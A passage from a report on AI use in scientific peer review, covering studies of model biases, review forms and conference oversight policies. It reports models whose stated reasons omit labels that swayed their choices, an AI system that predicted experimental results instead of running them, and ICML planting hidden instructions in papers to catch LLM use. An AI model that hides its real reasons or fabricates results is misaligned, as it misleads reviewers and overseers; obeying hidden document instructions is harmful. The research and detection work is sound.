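| Same essays, second set | 0.37 (median) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures rose even though the humans' scores hadn't changed. The measure depends heavily on the essays and on which graders are included in the analysis, so halo figures from different studies can't be compared. Sunkavalli treats the second comparison as the better estimate but considers the question open because that check was not originally planned. For now, there is no good evidence that models show a stronger halo effect than trained humans.

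Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheaper models on 125 essays. A conference could try the same with papers, but it would have to hide the model's other answers from it as it scores each criterion, which the AAAI system does not do.

The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average scores differed in every pair. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, or about two thirds of a scoring step on each criterion. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest difference was 19 points, between two versions of Claude Opus. A low score for one criterion may therefore reflect the model version as much as the text.

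Student essays are shorter than papers and have no proofs or experiments, and the criteria for good writing may overlap more or less than soundness and originality do. The models in the audit also returned only numbers. A review form requires comments too, and writing them might strengthen or weaken the halo effect.

### Flat scores in AI-written reviews

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, published in January 2026, found a related problem in a study of real papers. The researchers had GPT-4o complete the ICLR form for 540 papers from the 2025 conference. They set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating as a rough measure of quality. They plotted the average scores of the AI reviews and the remaining human reviews against that rating.

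Human scores for soundness, presentation and contribution rose with paper quality. GPT-4o's scores for all three followed similar, nearly flat curves. Its overall ratings were almost all 6 or 7, and it reported a confidence of 4 out of 5 almost every time. On the 480 papers that showed little sign of AI-written text, it scored presentation about half a point higher than the human reviewers did, soundness about one point higher and contribution about 1.3 points higher, on a four-level scale.

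A halo effect could produce this pattern, but so could a model that gave every paper a 3 without forming any impression. The curves are averages, so they can't show whether the three scores rise and fall together from paper to paper. In either case, scores that hardly differ between weak and strong papers can't explain why one paper deserves acceptance and another doesn't. The confidence field was just as uninformative, so an area chair couldn't use it to tell which reviews to trust. GPT-4o is an old model, and Guo's results suggest that some newer ones give much lower scores, though those scores can also cluster in a narrow range.

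### STRICTA and the steps of an expert review

Even a detailed form leaves out most of the thinking between reading a paper and scoring it. Dycke, Zečević and colleagues (2024) tried to write that thinking down in *STRICTA*. They interviewed two experienced biomedical researchers about how they assess a paper and turned the answers into a graph of 45 connected steps that ends in a verdict. At each step, the reviewer reads a section, extracts information (such as the results in a figure), or draws a conclusion from earlier answers (such as whether the results are plausible).

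More than 40 biomedical researchers and students worked through the graph for 22 papers and gave 4,371 answers. Agreement on the yes/no steps was moderate (0.42 on a scale similar to kappa). The written answers were most alike when people extracted information from the paper and differed most when they had to use their own background knowledge. A graph like this can therefore show at which step two reviewers disagree, which their overall ratings can't.

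Dycke and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the yes/no answers and used it to simulate what would happen if they changed one answer. The effect of a step is:

effect = chance of a positive verdict if the answer is yes − chance if the answer is no

| Question, in simplified wording | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Do the conclusions fully answer the research questions? | 0.37 |
| Are the conclusions relevant? | 0.20 |
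| Is the paper clear and concise? | 0.20 |
| Does the paper report its results adequately for the methods? | 0.00 |
| Are these the usual figures for the methods? | −0.01 |

In the simulation, clear writing raised the chance of a positive verdict by 20 percentage points, as much as relevant conclusions did. Reviewers might not think to list good writing among their reasons for accepting a paper. Of the 25 negative verdicts the researchers also examined, 60% would have been positive with a different answer on whether the figures matched the text.

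Calling these effects causal assumes that the graph is right. Nobody changed a real paper to see whether a real expert's verdict would change. An expert could also form an opinion while reading the first page and answer the later steps to suit it, in which case the graph would record a justification for that opinion rather than how the expert reached it.

Dycke and colleagues gave models a paper and a human's final verdict, and asked them to fill in the steps that could have led to it. On the yes/no steps, GPT-4o scored 0.72 for agreement with the human answers, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for one human against the others. When it received a person's answers to the preceding steps, it scored 0.88. A model can therefore supply a fairly convincing set of reasons for a verdict it had no part in. This could help both a reviewer who has thought carefully but struggles to write it up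 and one who has barely read the paper, and their completed forms might look the same.

### Do models state their real reasons?

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention what influences them. Six models chose the better of two texts and filled in a form with two fields, one for the choice and one for a brief reason. The researchers added false labels to the texts, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

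The date labels affected every model. On creative writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first text 9 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 than when it was labeled 1950. The difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Yet four of the six models never mentioned the dates in their reasons, and the other two did so in 1% and 5% of cases.

On factual questions, two models mentioned the dates more often, Gemma 3 46% of the time and Qwen3 57%, but the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Preferring a 2025 answer to a factual question could be defensible, since the older one might be out of date, but then the stated reason should include the date. GPT-4o never mentioned it, even though the labels shifted its choices by 30 points.

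Authorship labels had smaller effects, and the models hardly ever mentioned them in their reasons. The models tended to prefer texts labelled as human-written to those labelled as AI-written. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with similar labels, also found that the labels changed the models' choices but were absent from their explanations.

These experiments used short texts and old models, so the effects may be larger or smaller when current models review papers. The form may also have contributed to the effects, since the field for the choice seems to have come before the field for the reason. Reversing the order might help, but Marioriyad and colleagues cite research in which models reasoned step by step before answering and still failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer.

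A justification on a review form can be accurate and relevant and still leave out what moved the score. If a review doesn't mention a paper's age or its famous authors, that is weak evidence that they didn't affect the score. Conference organizers who only read the reviews could easily miss a preference like the one Guo found for recently posted papers. They would be more likely to find it by changing the date on a sample of papers and rerunning the reviews.

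Authors can check a listed weakness against their own paper, and a real fault is worth fixing whether or not it caused the low score. But if something else caused the low score, fixing the fault may not raise it.

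## What do structured AI reviews miss or misjudge?

A reviewer can answer a question about originality without knowing the field. Suppose a paper proposes a method that statisticians published ten years ago under another name. A model that doesn't know the older work can give the paper a high score for originality and repeat the authors' explanation of what is new. The completed form would not show whether the model had searched the literature.

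A fixed list also has no item for a fault that its designers didn't foresee. For example, a program might seem to detect pneumonia when it has learned to recognise the X-ray machine at the hospital with the sickest patients. No question on the NeurIPS author checklist covers this kind of mistake. A reviewer could report it under weaknesses on the review form, but nothing on the form would prompt them to look for it.

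### Which qualities AI reviews criticise

*Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared what eight models and human experts focused on in reviews of 676 rejected ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2024. The experts' points came from the area chairs' summaries, with details from the individual reviews. A model labelled each strength and weakness by the quality it concerned, such as novelty, clarity or validity (soundness and rigour).

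An early version of the study, *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, reports how often the models and experts criticised the same quality. When the experts criticised a paper's novelty, the models also did so in at most 11% of cases, and the largest Llama model in fewer than 1%. The models often praised novelty, but the experts had praised it in only about half of those cases.

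The models matched the experts on validity at least 98% of the time, but the comparison ignored what the criticism was. Because the experts criticised validity in about nine papers out of ten, a review with any complaint about the experiments would nearly always have matched.

The prompt asked for strengths and weaknesses without naming any criteria, so a form with a field for originality would at least have made the models address it. But such a field doesn't guarantee that models will divide their criticisms among the qualities as people do. *Beyond Imitation* repeated the test with newer models and several reviewing systems, and measured how far each one differed from the human division, with 0 meaning an exact match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.09. GPT-5.1 scored 0.49, slightly worse than the much older GPT-4o mini (0.44), and still emphasized validity over novelty.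 AgentReview, which uses an ICLR-style rubric, scored 0.09, but a system that uses the NeurIPS template scored 0.43. The systems ran on different models, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the form.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* found that complaints about missing comparisons with other methods were more common in LLM reviews than in human reviews, while complaints about computing costs were less common. This difference can be useful, because a conference that already has human reviewers may want an AI review that raises different issues.

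### Judging novelty

Requiring a model to comment on novelty doesn't make the comment reliable. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) tested models on research questions, which are easier to judge than whole papers. The models rated AI-generated questions as highly novel and strongly preferred them to questions from real papers. Experts preferred the questions from real papers, which they found broader and less obvious.

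The models did much better when the researchers told them more specifically to assess how narrow each question was. Their answers then closely matched the experts' views on which questions were less obvious. A form might therefore get better answers by asking about particular signs of novelty than by asking for a single originality score.

### PRISM

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared AI and human reviews without assuming that the human ones were correct. They used 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and five AI reviewing systems, including TreeReview. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite split each review into separate statements and labelled them, and formulas turned the labels into scores from 0 to 1:

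- Depth: how much of the review is evidence, and whether that evidence refers to the paper or to other research
- Novelty: how well published research supports the review's statements about novelty
- Flaws found: the share of known flaws that the review mentions, with separate scores for critical and minor flaws
- Prioritisation: whether critical flaws come before minor ones
- Constructiveness: whether comments are specific, justified, practical and polite, and suggest solutions

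Phan and colleagues built the list of known flaws by pooling the criticisms from all the human and AI reviews of a paper and having the model check each one against the manuscript. Experts agreed with the model 77% of the time about whether a flaw was real. The list omits flaws that every reviewer missed, so all the detection rates are probably too high.

| | Human reviews | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system |
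|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.49 | 0.34 (TreeReview) | 0.48 (CycleReviewer) |
| Novelty | 0.80 | 0.77 (DeepReview) | 0.85 (SEA) |
| Critical flaws found | 0.31 | 0.20 (SEA) | 0.64 (Reviewer2) |
| Minor flaws found | 0.25 | 0.18 (CycleReviewer) | 0.47 (Reviewer2) |
| Prioritisation | 0.98 | 0.97 (DeepReview) | 0.98 (SEA) |
| Constructiveness | 0.56 | 0.49 (SEA) | 0.64 (DeepReview) |

Reviewer2, which first writes questions about the paper and then uses them to write its review, found about twice as many critical flaws as a human review. About 3.6% of its criticisms were invalid, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer, though the model that checked them tended not to reject criticisms. The two-step design may not be why Reviewer2 found more flaws, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 69% of the critical flaws with a single prompt on a subset of 60 papers.

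The depth scores depend heavily on the judging model and its prompt, and the novelty scores are even less reliable. A claim that a paper is new counts as supported if the search finds nothing similar, but a claim that it isn't new counts only if the search finds the specific earlier work. This favours reviewers that accept the authors' claims of novelty. SEA, which had the highest novelty score, called the work novel in 83% of its statements about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers. DeepReview, the only system that searched the literature, had the lowest share, at 41%, and the lowest novelty score.

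The search performed poorly, finding only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, and for more than half of the reviews it retrieved the paper under review. The complaints about novelty in the AAAI-26 survey are probably a better guide to this weakness than PRISM's scores.

### Accepted and rejected papers

Phan and colleagues also compared the reviews of accepted and rejected papers. The share of critical flaws that human reviews found was 4.9 percentage points higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones. For the five AI systems, almost none of the scores differed significantly between the two groups. Phan and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers apply much the same standard regardless of a paper's merit.

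This could be an advantage. People may search harder for faults in a paper they already dislike, or go easy on one they recognise as a famous group's work, while a model might check both equally carefully. But PRISM did not test for reputation effects, and models seem to show them too. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which authors' affiliation, seniority and publication history influenced AI reviewers. In Guo's study, Opus 4.6 recommended accepting every paper it recognised.

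It could also mean that AI reviews fail to single out fatal flaws. If a review lists a broken proof among ten other weaknesses, and reviews of good papers have similar lists, an area chair can't easily tell which paper to reject. PRISM can't settle this, because it puts all serious problems in one "critical" category, whether or not they invalidate the paper.

The finding is also weaker than it looks. Each flaw score is the share of a paper's flaws that the system finds, so very different reviews can get the same score. If a rejected paper has ten critical flaws and an accepted one has four, a system that finds half of the flaws in each gets the same score for both, even though it lists five flaws for the rejected paper and two for the accepted one.

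The AI systems' scores also varied more from paper to paper, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for critical flaws, compared with 0.16 for human reviews. Even with 300 accepted and 300 rejected papers, a gap of 4.9 points would be only about two standard errors for an AI system, which is too small to be significant after Phan and colleagues' correction for testing several measures. Human reviews had also influenced the decisions to accept or reject papers, so the two were bound to be related.

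*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* found that overall ratings from newer models separate accepted papers from rejected ones. But none of the three models it tested rated the papers that ICLR chose for talks significantly higher than those accepted as posters. The median human rating was 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. This comparison also favours people, because their ratings were averages of several reviews and had helped to decide which papers got a talk.

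### Errors that nobody planted

Benchmarks with planted faults may overstate how well AI reviewers find faults nobody foresaw. *Beyond Imitation* inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 papers, one per copy. Its system reads a paper three times before writing a review under a few general headings. In at least one of four attempts, it found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims.

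They then tried the system on papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error. It identified the exact error in 16% of them and raised a similar concern in 26%. The best results from the three other systems were 9% and 18%.

Part of this drop has other causes. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine learning. Some authors' explanations were also vague. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9, and when a review questioned that lemma, the judging model did not count this as an exact match. But planted errors can be easier to spot. In a sample of 50, human raters thought 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them.

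### Confident writing

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether writing style affects AI reviews. They took 504 anonymised ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four ways without changing the research. Two versions had features typical of native or non-native English, and the other two sounded more confident or more cautious. In a cautious version, for example, "is challenging" might become "appears challenging". Six models then reviewed every version on a form with four criterion scores and an overall rating from 1 to 10.

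Native and non-native versions received almost the same ratings, and none of the models had a significant preference. All six preferred the confident versions to the cautious ones:

| Model | Confident minus cautious, average rating | Standard deviation between runs | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
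| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.2 | 1.24 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The second column of figures comes from ten reviews of each of ten unchanged papers. For every model, the average effect of style was smaller than the variation between these repeated reviews, so an author who compared two reviews of one paper could easily miss the effect. Over 504 papers, the random variation mostly cancels out. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would typically shift the average difference by about 0.03 points (0.49 × √2 / √504), far less than the 0.4 observed.

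Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached different decisions on the native and non-native versions of 16% of papers, even though it did not consistently prefer either. It accepted only the native version of 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%. With the confident and cautious versions, the share of changed decisions rose to 23.8%, and nearly all of the changes favoured the confident version.

Most of the effect came from penalising caution. All six models rated the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two rated the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging phrases as the originals. Some readers would reasonably take that much hedging as a sign of weaker evidence, although the rewriting instructions were meant to keep every claim the same.

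Although clarity had its own score, reviews of the versions written in a confident style were more positive about the method, theory and contribution as well as the presentation.

### Papers written by AI

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers preferred papers written by AI. DeepSeek models wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR papers, and three models reviewed both sets. The AI-written papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.5, which is not a DeepSeek model, so the preference was not limited to models reviewing text from their own family.

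Human annotators did not share this preference. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI-written paper, two annotators each judged which paper was better without knowing who had written either. They chose the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%), and called the other three ties. If annotators had no preference, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. These pairs were also chosen for their extreme gaps, so the results don't show what people would have thought of the other 85.

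More worryingly, none of the experiments in the AI-written papers had taken place. To save money, the system predicted its results instead of running code. A reviewer who has only the text can't easily tell a real result from a plausible made-up one. The same problem arose when the NeurIPS assistant accepted unsupported checklist answers.

Li and colleagues also found that AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers about the limitations and risks of AI. They paired each of these papers with one that proposed a new method and had the same human rating. The papers about limitations scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower, depending on the model.

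### Writing for the reviewer

These preferences give authors a reason to write for the AI reviewer, for example by removing caveats or presenting a study of a model's failures as a new method. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human-written papers, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Polishing can make a paper easier to read, but removing a justified caveat makes it less accurate. *Beyond Imitation* also confirms that AI reviewers are still vulnerable to manipulation.

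Revising a paper in response to an AI review can improve it, but a better score doesn't prove that it did. Li and colleagues examined 22 papers before and after such revisions and checked the criticisms that had disappeared from the second set of reviews. Of the 174 that rewriting could have fixed, the revisions had addressed only 81. The other 93 problems were still in the papers, but the AI reviewer no longer mentioned them.

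### Do human reviewers have the same faults?

Human reviewers also miss errors and may respond to style, though the evidence is stronger for missed errors. In PRISM, human reviews found only 31% of the known critical flaws. The models may even be fairer than people about language. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment in which human reviewers seemed to give lower ratings to the same abstracts when the English sounded less native. But that evidence was preliminary, and the test of the models used non-native versions without grammatical mistakes.

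The reply is weaker for novelty and for AI-written papers, where experts and models disagreed. A model that rates nearly every paper's novelty highly gives an area chair little help, even though experts could be wrong about novelty too.

Human faults also do less damage when they vary between reviewers, whereas a preference built into a model affects every paper it reviews. In PRISM, 84% of the flaws found by human reviewers were each reported by just one of them. If four reviewers each found 31% of the critical flaws independently, together they would find 77% (1 − 0.69⁴). The real figure would be lower because some flaws are harder to see, but several reviewers should still find many more flaws than one would.

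### Open fields and criteria that vary

An open question, such as "Is there anything else the area chair should know?", lets reviewers report faults that the form's other questions don't cover. In the Elsevier pilot, about half of the reviewers added an ordinary report to their answers. Shin and colleagues found that models made about the same number of points whatever the paper, while the number varied for human experts. A model might therefore fill the field with something trivial unless the form explicitly says it can be left blank.

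None of these studies tested an open question on the review form. Researchers could plant faults that no other question on the form covers, then compare reviews with and without the open question. They would need to count false alarms as well as the faults found.

A model needs access to earlier research to judge novelty. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that retrieves related papers, compares their full text with each claimed contribution and cites the evidence for its judgements. Readers can check the comparison, but the system could still miss the closest earlier work. Its developers had not yet compared its judgements with those of human reviewers.

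Another remedy is to vary the criteria with the type of paper, as NeurIPS (2026) does with its five contribution types: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results. Besides excusing theory papers from experiments, NeurIPS gives reviewers these rules:

- A use-inspired paper should address a real need outside machine learning, and may use unusual datasets if they suit that need.
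- A concept and feasibility paper can propose an idea too large to validate in one paper, but the idea must be highly novel and its claims well supported.
- A negative result must contradict something that people in the field widely believe. The authors don't have to offer a solution.

These rules address some of the faults above. A model that habitually asks for more comparisons could wrongly penalise a theory paper, and one that undervalues studies of limitations could mark down a negative result for not fixing the problem it identifies. The computer vision conference ECCV also gives reviewers separate instructions for each type, according to its *Guidance to Area Chairs on Contribution Types*.

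But some of the criteria require knowledge that a model may lack. Judging whether a negative result is surprising, for example, requires knowing what researchers in the field believe. The remedy also depends on authors choosing the right paper type, because nobody can change it after submission. A conference could test whether a model follows the instructions by submitting the same theory paper under two types. If it does, it should complain less often about missing experiments when the paper is labelled as theory, while its judgement of the proofs should stay the same.

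## How do forms and checklists help people oversee AI reviewing?

Conferences that use AI in reviewing usually promise that people will stay in charge. For that to be true, someone must be able to see what the AI did, have the time and knowledge to check it, have the power to overrule it, and answer for the result. A form can help with each of these, but can't fully provide any of them:

| What oversight requires | What a form can contribute | What must come from elsewhere |
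|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the AI did | A separate field for each judgement, and a field for declaring AI use | The prompt, the model's name and version, and a record of its steps |
| Time and knowledge | References that make a claim quicker to find in the paper | Fewer papers per person, and people who know the subject |
| Power to overrule | A field for the area chair's own reasons | Rules that leave the decision to a person |
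| Answering for the result | A signed declaration | Someone who checks the declaration, and a penalty if it is false |

Area chairs have little time to check reviews. ICML 2026 had about 1,700 area chairs for nearly 25,000 papers, or 14 papers and more than 50 reviews per chair. An area chair who spent ten minutes checking each review would need almost nine hours, without reading any paper in full. Reviewers are also short of time. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid, and are tempted to automate it.

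### AI feedback on human reviews at ICLR 2025

People have less to check when the AI comments on reviews instead of writing them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this at ICLR 2025 in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Their system looked for vague criticisms, questions the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. All ICLR reviews have the same fields, so a program could extract the summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions and leave out the scores.

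The system called Claude Sonnet 3.5 five times for each review:

1. Two separate calls each drafted comments on the review, using the paper's text.
2. A third call merged the two lists.
3. A fourth removed comments that were inaccurate, unclear or too trivial.
4. A fifth paired each remaining comment with the passage of the review that it concerned.

Four automated tests then checked that the feedback made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review, and had the right format. If it failed any test, the system started over, and if the second attempt also failed, the reviewer received no feedback. Reviewers who received feedback got it about an hour after submitting their review and were free to ignore it. Authors and area chairs never saw it.

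Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews. Of these, 18,946 received feedback. The system classified another 2,692 as already good enough, and the feedback for the other 829 failed the tests twice.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the first figure leaves out reviews that needed no feedback, while the control group includes similar ones. If reviewers revised the 3,521 omitted reviews at the control group's rate, the figure for all selected reviews would be 23.9%, and the effect would be 14.5 percentage points instead of 17, which is still large.

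Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 2.4 per revised review, and the revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. In a blind comparison, machine-learning researchers found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Some of that preference may be due to length. In Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, padding reviews raised their marks, though the padding was much longer than 80 words.

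The feedback also led to more discussion. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, authors' replies were 48 words longer on average when the reviewer had been selected for feedback, and those reviewers wrote longer answers. Reviewers who received feedback were also more likely to change their scores after the authors replied. The feedback could affect decisions only indirectly, through these exchanges and score changes, and a changed score is not necessarily more accurate.

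### Who checks the automated checks?

None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was true. Suppose the system generates a comment that section 5 already contains the experiment the reviewer asked for. The comment could be constructive, correctly addressed, new to the reviewer and properly formatted even if the experiment isn't there. Only the fourth model call was meant to catch that mistake.

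It is also unclear how often the tests themselves were wrong. Thakkar and colleagues wrote up to five example cases for each test and adjusted the prompts until the tests handled all of them correctly. They then adjusted the whole system until its feedback on 50 poor reviews passed every test. Success on examples used for tuning is weak evidence of the error rate on thousands of new reviews. At the conference, about 96% of the feedback passed, but this figure does not measure how often the tests were right to pass it.

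The second attempt gives bad feedback another chance to pass the tests. If the tests wrongly approve 10% of bad feedback and both attempts are bad, the chance that one of them reaches the reviewer is 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). To measure the real error rates, people would have to judge random samples of both the feedback that passed and the feedback that failed.

The reviewers, who had read the paper and could reject any suggestion, were the final safeguard. Nearly three quarters of the reviews that received feedback did not change, but this doesn't show how carefully reviewers considered the suggestions, because the data don't separate those who checked a comment and rejected it from those who never opened it.

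### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML tested two policies on reviewers' own use of AI to see whether the rules make a difference. One banned LLMs entirely, while the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge papers. Authors could insist on the ban, and reviewers could say which policy they preferred.

Dudík and colleagues studied the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy. They randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy:

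| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average overall rating (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Only the difference in length is clearly larger than chance would explain. Area chairs also rated the reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, but adjusting for length removed about half of that difference.

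In a second experiment, Dudík and colleagues randomly assigned the policies to reviewers who had agreed to follow either one. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the overall ratings differed by an average of 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

These results show that the choice of policy hardly mattered, but they are weaker evidence about AI use itself, because many reviewers ignored the policy. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 48.2% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed AI use for only 13% of reviewers, the difference between these figures, and affected ratings in no other way, the experiment can't rule out that AI use raised those reviewers' ratings by as much as 0.55 points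 (0.071 / 0.128). The gap in AI use reported in the follow-up survey was much wider, at 69 percentage points, which would reduce that maximum to about 0.1 points.

The experiment also can't show what would happen if reviewers let a model judge the paper, since neither policy allowed this.

### What a ticked box is worth

Every ICML reviewer had to tick a box on the review form confirming that they had "fully complied" with their assigned policy. In the anonymous survey, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%) or identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%).

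These rates may not apply to all reviewers. The survey was voluntary, it excluded people the conference had already caught, and reviewers who had won awards were overrepresented. Adjusting for the awards changes the figures only slightly, to 23.3% and 35.9%. Not everyone who broke the rules was lying. Almost 10% of respondents were unsure which policy they had been under, and many said they had not known where the limits were. For instance, the permissive policy did not mention using a model to check technical correctness, which 40.7% of the reviewers under it had done.

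Reviewers had to tick the box to submit a review, so every submitted review had it ticked, and area chairs couldn't use it to decide which reviews to look at more closely. An optional question about AI use would be more informative, but only if reviewers answered it honestly.

ICML also caught some violations by hiding instructions in the papers under the ban. These told any LLM reading the paper to include two particular phrases in its output. The organisers searched the reviews for these phrases and checked each match by hand. They flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted using a model. This method detects a violation only if the reviewer gives the file to a model, the model follows the instructions, and the phrases remain in the submitted review. The conference rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the ban.

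The ban still had some effect. Reviews under it were more often human-written, and 61.7% of the reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM cited the policy. A declaration seems to influence people who want to follow the rules, and it gives the conference grounds to punish reviewers it catches breaking them. But it is poor evidence that any particular reviewer complied.

Dudík and colleagues suggest replacing general statements with a form where reviewers describe what they did, such as using a model to check that Theorem 2 was correct. An area chair would then know to look at Theorem 2. Some respondents wanted conferences to provide an approved model that records how reviewers use it. These records would be better evidence than declarations, although reviewers could still use another model privately.

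Area chairs, who oversee reviewers, also use AI. Of the 160 in the survey, 46.9% had used an LLM, and ICML had given them no specific guidance about it. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked a model to combine different reviewers' views. If a model wrote one of those reviews, an area chair might see its criticisms only after another model had summarised them.

### Who decides at CHI 2027

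*AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed division of responsibility for CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. It describes four tools. One checks whether a submission is complete, one matches papers with reviewers, and one helps with desk rejection (rejecting a paper without sending it to reviewers). The fourth uses a rubric to write a report on a paper, but CHI is not using it in its 2027 peer review.

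People make every important decision about a paper. Cox and colleagues add that having a "human in the loop" is not enough. A conference must also make clear what the tool produces, who sees it, what they should do with it, and what happens if they disagree with it. If a chair has to write a justification for overruling a tool but not for agreeing with it, agreeing will be less work even when the tool is wrong.

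Two days before CHI published this explanation, Echtler (2026) publicly asked the organisers to release the rubric or prompt for "Assisted Desk Rejects" and to name the model. This is a reasonable request for any system that fills in a rubric. Authors who see only the answers can't tell whether the questions suited their kind of paper, and Guo's comparison of Claude versions shows how much the choice of model can affect a rating. On its 2027 page for authors, CHI lists assisted desk rejects among the tasks where it is piloting AI tools, so authors who read only that page could get a different impression of what the AI does.

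### Numbered complaints at ARR

ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* let authors help oversee reviews by reporting problems, and the area chair judges each report. Authors identify each problem with a numbered code, such as I1 for criticisms that are not specific or I3 for scores that the text does not support. If a reviewer gives a low soundness score without finding a major fault, ARR considers the review an unfaithful explanation and wants it revised. Reviewers rate their excitement about the paper separately and don't have to justify that score, so they can express personal taste without lowering the soundness score.

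These codes would work equally well for AI reviews. A vague criticism is a problem whoever wrote it, so the area chair doesn't have to find out whether the reviewer used a model. Authors also know their papers best, but they have an interest in discrediting negative reviews, so someone still has to check their complaints.

ARR also lists common but weak criticisms, such as that a method is too simple or that the paper could have included another experiment. REVAS, the tool that comments on draft reviews, now looks for some of these. It covered 10 of the 17 criticisms then on the list, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026). Reviewers can paste in their list of weaknesses and decide what to do with the comments. REVAS doesn't suggest scores or new criticisms, and it has no role in decisions. Reviewers are asked on the form whether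 they used AI tools, and REVAS is one of the possible answers. Authors can see the reply.

In a first trial in March 2026, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and by its own measure the reviews improved after editing. This may show only that reviewers learned to satisfy the tool. As a better test, ARR plans to check whether the number or type of authors' complaints changes.

At ARR, REVAS receives only the text of the review. This keeps the paper confidential, but the tool can't check whether an experiment the reviewer calls missing is in the paper. A review can therefore be wrong even if it meets REVAS's standards for being specific, polite and well supported.

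### Rating the reviews at ICML

ICML area chairs rate each review from 0 to 6. An average review gets a 3. A 6 is for a review that helps the authors improve the paper substantially or contains information crucial to the decision. The lowest rating is for reviews that are generic enough to fit any paper, are short and dismissive, or appear to be entirely LLM-generated.

The last of these mixes up who wrote a review with how good it is. An area chair who suspects that a model wrote an accurate and detailed review could justify either a 0 or a 5. The suspicion could also be wrong. Dudík and colleagues cite research in which detection programs often labelled human reviews as AI-written after a model had only polished them. Separate fields for quality and suspected rule-breaking would be clearer. The scale also doesn't record whether the area chair checked any of the criticisms against the paper.

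### Labels at PREreview

PREreview is a website where people publish reviews of preprints, which are papers posted online, often before a journal has accepted them. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that reviewers must declare any AI use that contributed ideas or the overall structure of a review. The site then puts an "AI-supported review" label near the top, places the review in the public domain, and does not add it to the reviewer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work. Hiding AI use violates the code of conduct, though using AI is not necessarily a violation.

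PREreview doesn't require reviewers to declare occasional help with grammar or style, because it worries that doing so would make readers think less of reviewers writing in a second language.

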